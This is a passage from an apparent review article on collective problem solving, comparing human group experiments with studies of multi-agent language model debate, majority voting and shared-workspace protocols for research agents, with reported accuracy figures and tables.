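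Lazer and Friedman's model predicted that slow networks would eventually find better solutions to complex problems. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, tested this prediction on people in 256 online games. In each game, sixteen players searched a map for oil and could see where their neighbours in the network had drilled and how much they had found. The map had features that were supposed to favour slow networks, but groups did better in networks where information had fewer steps to travel.

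*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) found the reverse with 180 data scientists. Over 15 rounds, they chose which variables to include in a statistical model so that it would predict well, a task close to the work of research agents. One trial offered 14 variables, and so 16,384 possible models. Each of the eight trials compared two groups, with ten people each in seven trials and twenty each in the last. Every member saw four solutions, and the groups differed only in where these came from. One group saw the four best solutions among all their colleagues on a leader board, while the other saw the solutions of four fixed neighbours.

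After the first round, the average solution in the leader-board groups was 69 percent better than in the groups with fixed neighbours. By the end, the groups with fixed neighbours had both a better average solution and a better top solution in all eight trials. They found the best possible model in four trials, and the leader-board groups never found it. Both kinds of group spent the same share of their turns exploring, but people who had all copied the same early leader explored the same small area.

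The rules of the two tasks probably account for much of the disagreement. Brackbill and Centola's participants could add or remove only one variable at a time, and the software returned them to their previous model if the new one scored worse, so someone who had copied the leader could hardly move away from that model. Mason and Watts' players could drill anywhere on the map at any time. The rule for copying also matters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, while sparser ones do better when members copy whoever is doing best. A public leader board encourages agents to copy whoever is doing best, so it is riskier if they then make only small changes.

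A protocol can also limit when group members see one another's work. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked 309 people, in groups of three, to find the shortest route through all 25 cities on a map. In some groups, members saw one another's routes in every round; in others, only in certain rounds; and in the rest, never. Groups with constant contact had good average routes but found the best possible route less often than groups with no contact. Groups with intermittent contact had similarly good averages and found the best route about as often as groups with no contact.

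If a research group can reliably verify results, only its best one may matter. By that measure, intermittent contact avoided the harm of constant contact but did no better than having people work independently. It did help the average member. Bernstein and colleagues also found that letting people save and reload their own best routes had much the same effect as constant contact, raising the average and reducing exploration. A shared record that always offers the current best script could have this effect on agents even if they never exchange messages. In Boston University's *Taking a Breather from Teamwork Produces the Best Results at Work*, Shore called the route task "very stylized". People doing it can only copy a route or change it, whereas in research it matters that people can combine what they know.

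### Anonymous rounds and open threads

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, combines several of these precautions. Experts answer a questionnaire privately. A coordinator collects the answers and returns a summary to everyone, sometimes with the reasons people gave but without their names. The experts then revise their answers, and after a few rounds the coordinator takes the mean or median. The experts don't have to wait to speak, they give their first answers before seeing anyone else's, and they don't know which answer came from the most senior person. Several AI systems now use this procedure.

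The evidence on Delphi is favourable but uneven. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) in which both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy. An older experiment by Gustafson and colleagues (1973) found a clear benefit from conversation but none from written feedback. Becker points out that the people working alone in that experiment answered only once, while the groups answered several times, so the benefit may have come from a second attempt. In a later study by Navajas and colleagues (2018), small groups that talked gave better estimates than large numbers of independent people, and participants reported exchanging explicit arguments. Sharing reasons may therefore add something that an average alone can't.

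Anonymous answers and repeated rounds do little to prevent group error when most people are confidently wrong. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* tested a version of Delphi in the laboratory and found that a group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tempting the wrong answer was, as distinct from how hard the question was. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided. A debate protocol that forces every agent to pick an answer in the first round removes the option of being undecided.

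Polymath took almost the opposite approach to Delphi, with named contributors and no rounds. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a mathematical problem in public. The first project looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable complete lines in high-dimensional noughts and crosses. Gowers asked for short comments, each with a single idea, posted before the writer had worked it out in private. Contributors numbered their comments for reference and kept a wiki for summaries. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 mathematical comments. Gowers then announced that they had probably succeeded, and the proof turned out to be correct.

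A later project, Polymath8, suited the format even better. In 2013 Yitang Zhang had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. Contributors lowered this bound to 4,680 and then, using James Maynard's new method, to 246. They had a single number to improve, and others could check each proposed step. The wiki kept the best bound so far and the arguments behind it, so newcomers could start from the latest work.

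These projects show that a forum combined with a shared record can support original research, but not that this arrangement was the best one, because no comparable group worked on the same problems in another way. The contributors also included some of the world's strongest mathematicians. Other projects stalled, including Polymath3, which ended without a solution to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

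### Good groups or able members

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, gave a range of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 40 percent of the variation. This factor was only weakly related to members' individual intelligence, but it was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took more equal shares of the conversation.

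Critics disputed both parts of the claim. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed published data and judged the evidence for a general factor weak. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that members' individual IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups, while equal turn-taking made no difference. A meta-analysis by Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It supported the general factor and found that how a group collaborated predicted its score on that factor better than its members' skill did.

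The meta-analysis has far more data than its critics, although Woolley co-wrote it. But the groups in this research mostly collaborated as they liked while researchers measured how they did it, so some groups may have shared the conversation more equally because they were more able. Testing whether equal turns help would require imposing them on some groups and not on others, as Diehl and Stroebe did with waiting.

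### From people to language models

Some of these findings depend on human limits that agents don't have. Five agents can write at the same time, and an agent that waits doesn't lose its train of thought. But if agents speak one after another in a free-form simulation, later speakers still read everything said before them, which might narrow their ideas for a different reason. Agents also have no career to protect. In one of Diehl and Stroebe's experiments, people who expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them produced about 26 ideas instead of 47. Delphi's anonymity may help agents less, unless a label such as "lead scientist" makes them defer.

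The arithmetic behind hidden profiles applies more easily to AI agents. If agents mention only part of what they know, a fact that four of them hold will come up more often than a fact that one holds, even if embarrassment plays no role. Researchers have since given hidden profiles to language models to measure how much they leave unsaid.

The gains from seeing others' answers are the least certain to transfer to AI agents. In Becker's networks, people made different mistakes, and those closer to the truth held on to their answers. Copies of one language model share their training, so on some questions no copy will be close to the truth. Language models also tend to agree with what they read. If accurate agents change their answers as readily as inaccurate ones, the group's answers will converge around the same wrong average, as the guesses of 60, 90 and 120 did when everyone moved halfway.

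## Experiments on debate between language models

In Becker's networks, the people whose answers were closest to the truth changed them least, so discussion moved the groups' answers towards it. Researchers test whether language models do the same by having them debate questions with known answers and comparing each agent's answers before and after it reads the others'.

### The procedure

A standard debate runs as follows:

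1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasoning.
2. The program copies every agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' next prompts.
3. Each agent keeps or revises its answer. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, usually two or three.
4. The program returns the most common final answer, or a judge (usually another language model) reads the debate and decides.

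Some designs make the vote a separate step. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), each agent receives a list of the final answers without the explanations and replies with the number of the answer it prefers.

Agents in a correct minority can be persuaded to change their answer during a debate. Suppose five agents have to work out how often a training script updates a model while reading 51,200 examples. Eight chips process 16 examples each at a time, and the script combines four such passes into each update. One update therefore uses 8 × 16 × 4 = 512 examples, and the answer is 100. Agents A and B get this right. C, D and E overlook the four passes, divide by 128 and answer 400. A then reads their three matching derivations, decides that the 16 examples must already include the four passes, and changes to 400. B is now alone and does the same in the next round. A vote before the debate would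 also have given 400, but the three-to-two split would have shown that the agents disagreed. After the debate, all five answer 400 and the vote shows no disagreement.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, surveyed 141 studies containing 151 debate designs. They count an exchange as debate only if at least two AI agents work on the same task and can put forward opposing arguments over several rounds, which excludes an agent that criticises its own work. They classify designs by who takes part, how the participants interact and how the group reaches a decision. In most designs, every agent reads every other agent's full messages, remembers only the current debate, and votes at the end. According to Motger and colleagues, researchers adopted this pattern by convention, not because systematic comparisons favoured it. A debate involves about a dozen design decisions,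 and papers often leave some of them unstated, so their results are hard to compare.

### Debate against a vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that debate beat single-model methods on six tasks, including arithmetic, factual questions and choosing chess moves. But a debate also produces more answers than a single model does. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, on school mathematics problems, a debate among three agents over two rounds did no better than a vote over the same number of independent answers. Several later evaluations also found no reliable advantage for debate over repeated sampling.

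In the experiments by Choi and colleagues mentioned earlier, a plain vote beat debate and used less computing. They tested groups of five copies of the same small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B (7 and 8 billion parameters), on seven sets of questions. Longer debates did worse, with the Qwen model's average score falling from 73.8 percent after two rounds to 70.5 percent after five.

With the Qwen model, debate trailed the vote overall only because of mathematics. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99 percent of the time, a single agent 81 percent and a two-round debate 76 percent. On the five sets other than arithmetic and school mathematics, debate was slightly ahead of the vote, by 70.3 percent to 69.1. With the Llama model, debate trailed the vote on those five sets too, by 64.7 percent to 66.1. With both models, debates in which a central agent merged the others' answers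 in each round did worse than a single agent.

Choi and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost in debate by having each agent keep its answer if it matched the majority. By protecting the result that the vote had already given, this rule raised the Qwen model's two-round average from 73.3 to 76.3 percent, still just below the vote's 76.9 percent.

Three studies from 2026 allowed the vote more computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 open models, comparing three agents debating over three rounds with a vote over nine independent answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) instead matched the two methods on estimated running time, using Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. *When Debate Helps* compared four debating agents with a vote over twenty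 answers from Qwen3-4B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each study.

| Study | Model and test | One agent | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, seven sets | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 open models, four sets | 80.4 | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, MMLU-Pro | 64.3 | 68.7 | 70.0 |
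| *When Debate Helps* | Qwen3-4B, eight sets | – | 71.6 | 74.8 |

The last two rows favour debate only weakly. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score near 70 percent by about 1.5 points, which is more than debate's lead in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment. Both methods answered the same questions, though, so the comparison is somewhat more precise than this suggests. In *When Debate Helps*, about three quarters of debate's lead comes from 60 questions on morals, where debate scored 50 percent and the vote scored 30. Without those questions, debate leads by 0.8 points.

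Ferreira and colleagues matched the number of answers, but debate still used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. Debate did clearly worse on their fifth task, writing short biographies, where 55.6 percent of the claims that judges could verify were right after a debate, compared with 64.6 percent in nine independently written biographies.

When debate helps, one exchange seems to be enough. Ferreira and colleagues found that ten teams of mixed models scored 84.6 percent before any exchange and 87.2 percent after one, with no further gain through the fifth round. Wunderlich and colleagues gained more from adding agents, up to four, than from adding rounds. Their best method was a mixture of agents rather than debate, and it scored 71.4 percent. In this method, several agents in each layer write new answers after reading only those of the previous layer, and a final agent combines the results.

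### How right answers turn wrong

Debate can change many answers without changing average accuracy. *When Debate Helps* separates the answers that debate corrects from those it makes wrong. Suppose that a first vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and that at least one agent has the right answer on 15 of the other 30. If debate corrects six of those 15 and also finds one answer that no agent had, the group gains seven correct answers. If it also makes one in ten of the 70 wrong, the group loses seven and scores the same as the vote. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found roughly this pattern on open models, where debate was only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

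Studies differ on whether debate more often corrects agents' answers or introduces errors. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that more agents went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ferreira and colleagues found the reverse, with helpful changes in 7.6 percent of cases and harmful ones in 4.0 percent. The two studies used different models and questions, so neither result necessarily holds for debate in general.

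A model may change its answer just because it is asked again, regardless of what the other agents say. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) controlled for this by having agents revise their own answers in isolation. In the worst case, Ministral-3-8B scored 24.7 percent on hard arithmetic problems with a single attempt, 48.3 percent after isolated revision and 20.7 percent after debate. Isolated revision isn't a dependable substitute for debate, though, since in Wunderlich and colleagues' experiments a model that refined its own answer did worse than one that answered once.

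When other agents do cause an agent to change its answer, both their number and their arguments matter. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents solving logic puzzles ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time if they began in a correct majority, while pressure from a majority made other agents less likely to correct themselves. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) showed GPT-4o one wrong answer from a peer. GPT-4o adopted it in 64.4 percent of cases when it saw only the answer, 78.2 percent when the answer came with irrelevant reasoning, and 87.0 percent when it came with wrong reasoning specific to the question. The rates are high because the experimenters picked questions on which GPT-4o was easy to sway, but their order shows that a protocol that requires agents to give reasons also makes their wrong answers more persuasive.

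The same paper examined 487 cases in five-agent debates where an agent switched to a peer's answer only after reading the full reasoning. The agent went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. This is close to what Choi and colleagues' model predicts, since the arguments changed the agents' answers without making them more accurate overall.

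### What goes wrong between agents

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared 3,211 debates that had ended with a wrong answer with 500 successful ones. The tasks included medical, financial and ethical questions as well as code. Language models labelled the errors in each transcript, and their labels agreed well with those of human annotators. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35 percent. But the group kept a wrong understanding of the question in 60 percent of the failures and 8 percent of the successes, and agreed too early in 71 percent of the failures and 20 percent of the successes. The labelling models weren't told the outcome, but a model that recognises a wrong understanding can often guess that the debate failed.

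From the second round on, when agents first read one another's answers, individual reasoning errors became less common and errors of group agreement became more common. A correct minority changed the final answer in 5.8 percent of debates and failed to change it in 13.5 percent, as A and B did in the example.

About a third of the debates that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer, while 9 percent of those that began with a right majority ended with a wrong one. A correct minority brought about only a fraction of the recoveries. On medical questions, 56 percent of all debates recovered from a wrong first majority, but a correct minority was responsible in only 0.4 percent. Most of the right answers apparently emerged later, perhaps from a second attempt or from new evidence. We can't credit these answers to persuasion because there was no comparison group of agents that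 tried again alone.

Access to evidence had the largest effect of any design choice. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on questions that require several facts fell from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made groups change their answers less often but didn't improve accuracy.

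Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tested which parts of agents' messages mattered by masking one category of text at a time. The categories were answers, reasoning, verification, references to other agents' messages, and statements that an answer was unchanged. They used groups of three agents over three rounds, with two 32-billion-parameter models and 4,133 questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Masking the reasoning turned right results wrong in 5.7 percent of cases, more than masking any other category. Masking the answers helped more often than it hurt. In mathematics, it added about 17 points when identical agents replied one after another, possibly because each agent then had to finish the calculation itself.

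The more detailed results are unstable. When agents shared all their answers and then voted, masking references to one another's messages lowered mathematics scores by 38.7 points with one model and raised them by 8.9 with the other. Chun and Ahmed also tried using a program to send messages back up to three times if they lacked reasoning, a check or a reference to earlier messages. Groups then correctly answered between 4 and 30 percent of the questions they had got wrong both with and without masking, depending on the model and the subject. Some of this improvement may come from the extra attempts alone.

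The tone of a debate is also a poor guide to whether anyone has changed position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions. Agents given friendly instructions reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of replies, depending on the group, while those given hostile instructions did so in 9 to 20 percent. Yet the agents' final choice matched their first in over 92 percent of comparisons. A judge who relied on the agents' apparent agreement would mostly be measuring the effect of the instructions.

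### Sending corrections only to the agents concerned

*ExComm* (2026) describes a protocol that replaces general discussion with targeted corrections while the agents work. Several agents work on the same problem in parallel with tools such as a code interpreter, and each keeps a plan and a list of facts it believes. After every step, a separate module checks the lists for contradictions. If agent A has listed that an update uses 512 examples and agent C has listed 128, the module investigates with its own tools and sends the result only to those two agents. They add it to their lists as a suggestion and keep their original entries, because the module may be wrong. A second module compares the plans and redirects agents that are duplicating one another's work.

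Debate can work only if agents make different mistakes. In an analysis of four parallel agents, between 67 and 72 percent of errors contradicted another agent's beliefs. Errors shared by several agents made up 6 percent on competition mathematics and 14 percent on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files.

With Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, four ExComm agents averaged 46.2 percent over five sets of these problems. Four independent agents with a majority vote averaged 39.8, and a version of debate in which agents repeatedly shared their progress averaged 41.0. The agents' work was also less diverse under debate, with a diversity score of 53.0 against 60.5 for ExComm. Doubling the number of independent agents to eight raised their average to 44.7. On one of the mathematics sets, four ExComm agents slightly outscored the eight independent agents at a lower cost, so the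 gain doesn't come only from using more computation.

ExComm's advantage over debate could be due to its checker, a module that uses tools to investigate disputed claims. The debating agents had no such module, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of sending corrections to few agents from the benefit of checking them first. To isolate the effect of the protocol, an experimenter would have to send the same checked corrections to every agent.

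An ablation that added three changes one at a time gives part of the answer. On one set of mathematics problems, adding the checker raised the score from 65.3 to 68.3 percent. Storing the checker's results as suggestions, instead of overwriting beliefs with them, raised it to 71.4, and redirecting duplicate plans raised it to 72.5. On the hardest GAIA questions, the first two changes only raised the score from 9.0 to 9.3, and redirecting plans then raised it to 14.8. Most of the gain on these questions came from keeping the agents on different paths, which an orchestrator could do without passing on any findings.

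### Asking one colleague

In ExComm, a module decides when agents need information, whereas in *Ask on Demand* (2026) each agent decides for itself. The agent writes a request that states what is missing, what it already knows and which decision depends on the answer. A small language model approves or refuses the request. If it approves, a text search finds the colleague whose work log best matches the request, and a language model answers from that log and quotes the relevant excerpts while the colleague keeps working.

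To train the small model, the developers replayed the same moment many times, approving the request in some runs and refusing it in others. They labelled a request as worth approving if approval improved the team's final result, or left it unchanged and saved tokens.

They tested teams of three agents on AppWorld, where tasks involve several apps, and WebShop, where agents buy products that match a description. Each agent attempted the whole task, and the program submitted the result of the most confident one. With Qwen3.5-35B, the percentages of completed tasks were:

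| Protocol | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 53.9 | 42.5 |
| Periodic sharing with everyone | 54.7 | 42.7 |
| Selective shared memory | 54.4 | 43.5 |
| Search of colleagues' notes | 59.7 | 43.2 |
| Ask on Demand | 62.8 | 45.5 |

Broadcasting and shared memory added almost nothing to independent work. With a smaller model on AppWorld, shared memory scored slightly higher than Ask on Demand, at 31.4 percent to 31.1 percent. The comparison may also favor Ask on Demand, because its approval model was trained on tasks from the same two benchmarks, while the two rival memory systems were adapted without training.

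Choosing when to ask mattered more than being able to ask. The AppWorld score was 56.7 percent when the program approved every request, 57.5 percent with an untrained approval model, and 58.3 percent with a randomly chosen colleague. The full system used 9 percent more tokens than independent agents on AppWorld and 8 percent fewer on WebShop.

The experiment also shows that the value of communication depends on the verifier. If a perfect verifier had picked the best of the three AppWorld results, Ask on Demand would have scored 73.6 percent and independent agents 67.2. This comes close to passing the hardest of He and colleagues' tests, which compares a group's success rate with the chance that at least one independent agent succeeds, although Ask on Demand used slightly more tokens. With nine agents, the figures were 89.2 and 88.3, so communication may add little to a large team with a good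 verifier. But when the program had to rely on the agents' own confidence to choose a result, nine communicating agents still led by 62.5 percent to 55.8.

### When debate helps

Debate helps most clearly when participants hold different evidence. Qian cites experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2024) in which a weaker model judged a debate between stronger ones. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, the judge did better with the debate than when it answered alone. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference in information. In the tasks with an article, the debaters gave the judge facts as well as arguments, which copies of one model with the same question cannot do for one another.

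In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, mixing different models helped, but voting provided the benefit without any discussion. When the first majority answer was wrong, mixed teams overturned it 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for teams of one model. Across 80 mixed teams, however, debate averaged 88.4 percent accuracy, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models averaged 89.4 percent. Giving copies of one model different personalities usually lowered accuracy.

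Debate also helps more when agents can check a claim against a source. In *L-MAD* (2026), agents answered legal questions using the text of the relevant article. A single agent often stopped at the main clause and missed an exception. When one agent in a debate pointed to the exception, the others could confirm it by reading the text. Agreement predicted accuracy here too. For mid-sized models, answers were right about 70 percent of the time when the vote was unanimous and 48 percent when it was split. A group could therefore use discussion or a verifier only on the quarter of questions that split the vote.

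### From short questions to research lasting days

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models and questions that take minutes to answer. The agents usually had little information to exchange, whereas research agents often have results that the others lack. Using 3.4 times as many tokens is also a minor expense if a training run costs far more than the messages about it.

Debate also has the disadvantage that its transcript grows with every round. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, the transcript sometimes filled the model's context window and left no room for an answer. In seven-agent debates with one model, 93 to 100 percent of the final replies on three tasks were empty, and the scoring program counted them as wrong. Debate seemed to trail a comparable vote by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to 0.1 after Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the window. Agents that work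 for days can't keep rereading everything the group has written.

A wrong belief can also do more damage in a long project, because agents may build on it for days before a test exposes it. Pitre and colleagues note that their debate experiments don't cover shared blackboards or long projects in which agents interact mainly through files and tools. AppWorld and GAIA come closer to such projects, but their tasks have a fixed goal. Research agents must also decide which experiment to run next, and what they read from one another can change that choice long before there is an answer to vote on.

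## Experiments that change how agents share work during a search

Agents that read one another's work during a search may build on a promising idea, but they may also drop better ideas of their own to copy it. In controlled experiments, the effect of communication has ranged from clearly worse results to a gain large enough for a team of five to do as well as 33 independent agents.

### Sharing formulas without their scores

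Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight of Teamwork*, had agents look for the formula behind a set of measurements, a task called symbolic regression. Each agent saw what the variables meant and five rows of data, then wrote a short discussion and proposed one formula. The main experiment used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 100 problems. Every arrangement had 50 calls to the model per problem, so groups of five worked for ten rounds. A program chose whichever of all the group's proposed formulas best fitted the training data, and Shi and colleagues scored it on data that no agent had seen.

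On their scale, a formula scores about 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average, and each additional point means the error is ten times smaller. The table compares each arrangement with five independent agents.

| Arrangement | What an agent reads besides its own answers | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50 calls | nothing | −0.43 | −0.63 to −0.27 |
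| Ring of five | one neighbour's latest answer | −0.33 | −0.49 to −0.18 |
| Star of five | the central agent's answer (the central agent reads all four others) | +0.03 | −0.08 to +0.13 |
| Complete network of five | everyone's answers from the round before | +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.34 |
| Ten independent agents, 5 calls each | nothing | +0.26 | +0.04 to +0.58 |

The ring scored an average of 0.33 points lower than five independent agents, which corresponds to about twice their error, but the median loss was only 0.01 points. On average, the ring did only slightly better than one agent that made all 50 calls. For the star and the complete network, the data are compatible with a gain or a loss. Splitting the calls among more independent agents helped most. Ten agents with five calls each scored an average of 0.70 points higher than one agent with 50 calls, which corresponds to about a fifth of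 its error, and did better on 86 of the 100 problems. The median gain was 0.11 points, so a minority of problems produced most of the improvement.

Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison on 41 problems with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with its reasoning switched off. The ring network again did worse than independent agents, by 1.18 points (0.48 to 2.04), and results for the other two networks were again inconclusive. About half of these problems ended in exact ties.

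Shi and colleagues call the network comparisons exploratory because they defined them after getting the first results. Their intervals also leave out variation between repeated runs of the same problem. Even ten independent agents beat the average prediction on only 38 of the 100 problems, so most of the formulas were poor. The comparisons matched the number of calls but not the number of tokens. This can't explain the ring's loss, because agents in a ring read more than independent ones.

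Communication also reduced variety. Independent groups proposed a median of 8.5 distinct formulas per problem, compared with 7 for the complete network, 5 for the star and 2 for the ring. One agent working alone also proposed 2. About four in five of the independent agents gave the same formula in at least 80 percent of their answers, as the lone agent did, but different agents repeated different formulas.

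Shi and colleagues tested whether the ring did badly because it lost variety, and found no support for this explanation. If it were right, the ring's score should have fallen furthest on the problems where it lost the most formulas, but the correlation between the two was −0.02. It was 0.08 for the complete network and 0.26 for the star. A follow-up analysis, which allowed for the possibility that variety helps on some problems and hurts on others, didn't support the explanation either. Counting formulas doesn't measure their quality, and having several different bad formulas is no better than having one.

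The ring's result seems to contradict Lazer and Friedman's model, in which slow networks do better on hard problems in the long run, but the two setups differ. Agents in the model copy a colleague's solution only if it is better than their own. Agents in this experiment never saw the program's scores for how well each formula fitted, so they had to judge a colleague's formula from five rows of data and a short argument. Agents in the ring also answered one after another, while those in the complete network all updated at once. The ring's loss may come from this difference in timing rather than from its small number of links.

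The comparison also depends on how the group's answer is chosen. When the program could choose only from the last round, as in most debates, the complete network fell from 0.10 points ahead of independent agents to 0.75 behind (0.25 to 1.56). The restriction hurt the complete network more because its groups had more often moved away from their best formulas by the end. A shared record that keeps every candidate with its score would have avoided this loss without changing who reads whom.

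### A shared workspace with scores

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents the scores that Shi and colleagues withheld. Identical agents work on the same task in the same file system, with no roles and no orchestrator. Their instructions amount to the following procedure:

1. The agent claims a numbered slot by creating a directory with that number. The operating system lets only one agent create each directory, so two agents can't hold the same slot.
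2. It writes its intended approach in the slot, along with something it will deliberately not assume, and reads the other slots. If a lower-numbered slot already has the same approach, it picks another.
3. It changes its solution, runs the task's own scoring and adds the score to a common log.
4. It adds useful findings, with evidence, to a second file, and failed ideas to a third.
5. It adopts a colleague's approach only if that approach has a clearly better, reproduced result, if its own is blocked, or if time is nearly up. Even then it keeps at least one difference.
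6. After three attempts without improvement, it switches to a different kind of approach that no active colleague is using.

Only the slots are enforced. The other rules are instructions that an agent could ignore. Under those rules, agent A from the earlier example would have to log its error of 3.27 with a way to reproduce it, and its colleagues would keep their own learning-rate schedules until someone had reproduced the result.

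Park and colleagues compared teams with the best result from the same number of independent agents, each with the same budget as a team member:

| Task | Runs compared | Independent agents | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, 3 agents | 64 single runs and 20 team runs per game | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 games solved, 5 agents | 64 single runs and 20 team runs per game | 2.2% | 8.0% |
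| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | best of 60 single runs; best of 20 teams of 3 | 0.883 | 0.945 |
| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, 72 hours | best of 12 single runs; best of 2 teams of 4 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| Packing score, Opus 4.6, 72 hours | best of 12 single runs; best of 2 teams of 4 | 0.893 | 0.922 |
| Size of a digit classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol, 96 hours | best of 4 single runs; 1 team of 4 | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes |
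| Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks passed, 2 agents | 4 single runs and 2 team runs per task | 62.4% | 60.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 provides the best evidence because it has the most runs. Its small grid games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra solve these games easily, so Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fails at most of them. They estimate from the single runs that it would take 13 independent agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five.

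Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. One of these was LP85, which lone agents never solved in 64 attempts but teams solved 65 percent of the time. The 33 independent agents would therefore match the teams' average by solving other games more often, without ever solving LP85. Communication raised the furthest level reached in 18 games and lowered it in seven, never by more than 0.85 of a level.

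Teams wrote almost twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but the extra tokens don't explain their higher success rates. To match those rates, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many output tokens as a team of three and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. These figures exclude the tokens agents read, which increase as the team's log grows.

Giving one agent the whole team's budget didn't help either. On another game, SB26, one agent with five times the usual number of actions never succeeded. At least one of five independent agents succeeded in about 8 percent of cases, and the team succeeded in 15 percent.

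The advantage of sharing appears only when agents have a large enough budget. Independent agents led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When Park and colleagues gave five communicating agents a fifth of the usual actions each, the team did worse than one agent with all of them on both games tested, probably because each agent could explore too little to have much to share.

On the other tasks, the evidence is a few very good runs. In the packing task, agents write a program that fits between 100 and 10,000 irregular shapes made of squares into a small rectangle, and the score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill. The three-hour comparison is reasonably fair, since 20 teams of three and 60 single runs both use 60 agents. But it compares only the best run on each side, so it doesn't show how well a typical team did. The 72-hour teams scored lower than the best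 three-hour team, probably because there were only two 72-hour teams per model. The result on digit classifiers comes from a single team, although that team also beat the best known human solution, which takes 2,461 bytes.

No ablation separates the parts of the protocol. Park and colleagues added the communication prompt only to team members' task instructions, but the prompt includes advice that a lone agent could also follow, such as never stopping early and changing approach after three failures. In ARC-AGI-3, the program also made agents that were ahead wait for slower teammates. Some of the gain may come from better search habits or from these pauses. A fair test would give independent agents the same advice and let each keep a private log.

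### Passing improvements on

The transcripts contain exchanges that independent agents could not have had. In the best three-hour packing run, agent 1 proposed placing each piece where it would touch as many other pieces as possible, but its program was too slow, and the score hardly changed for half an hour. Agent 2 then rebuilt the method from agent 1's message alone and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. Agent 3 added a bonus for touching the walls of the box, and later refinements brought the score to 0.945. The best lone agent also tried to maximise contact, but its score was lower after three hours.

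The team that compressed the digit classifier gained from keeping a branch that had fallen behind. Agent 1's version took 1,993 bytes when the group's best took 1,970. Agent 1 combined its version with agent 2's smaller output layer and, after several failures, reached 1,959 bytes. Agent 2 then reordered some of the stored values and saved two more bytes. A record that kept only the current best file would have lost the idea that made this possible.

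Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. A task requires several improvements in sequence, and a verifier confirms each one. Independent agents succeed when the fastest agent has made every improvement alone. In a team, all agents continue from an improvement as soon as one agent finds it, so a different agent can be the fastest at each step.

Suppose a task requires five improvements in sequence, and each takes an agent ten hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. One agent needs 50 hours on average. The fastest of four independent agents needs about 29. A team of four that shares each improvement needs 12.5, because the first of four searches succeeds after an average of 2.5 hours at each step. If the teammates work in pairs and both members of a pair run the same search, the team needs 25 hours and loses most of its advantage over independent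 agents. If the task has only one step, the team is as fast as the fastest independent agent.

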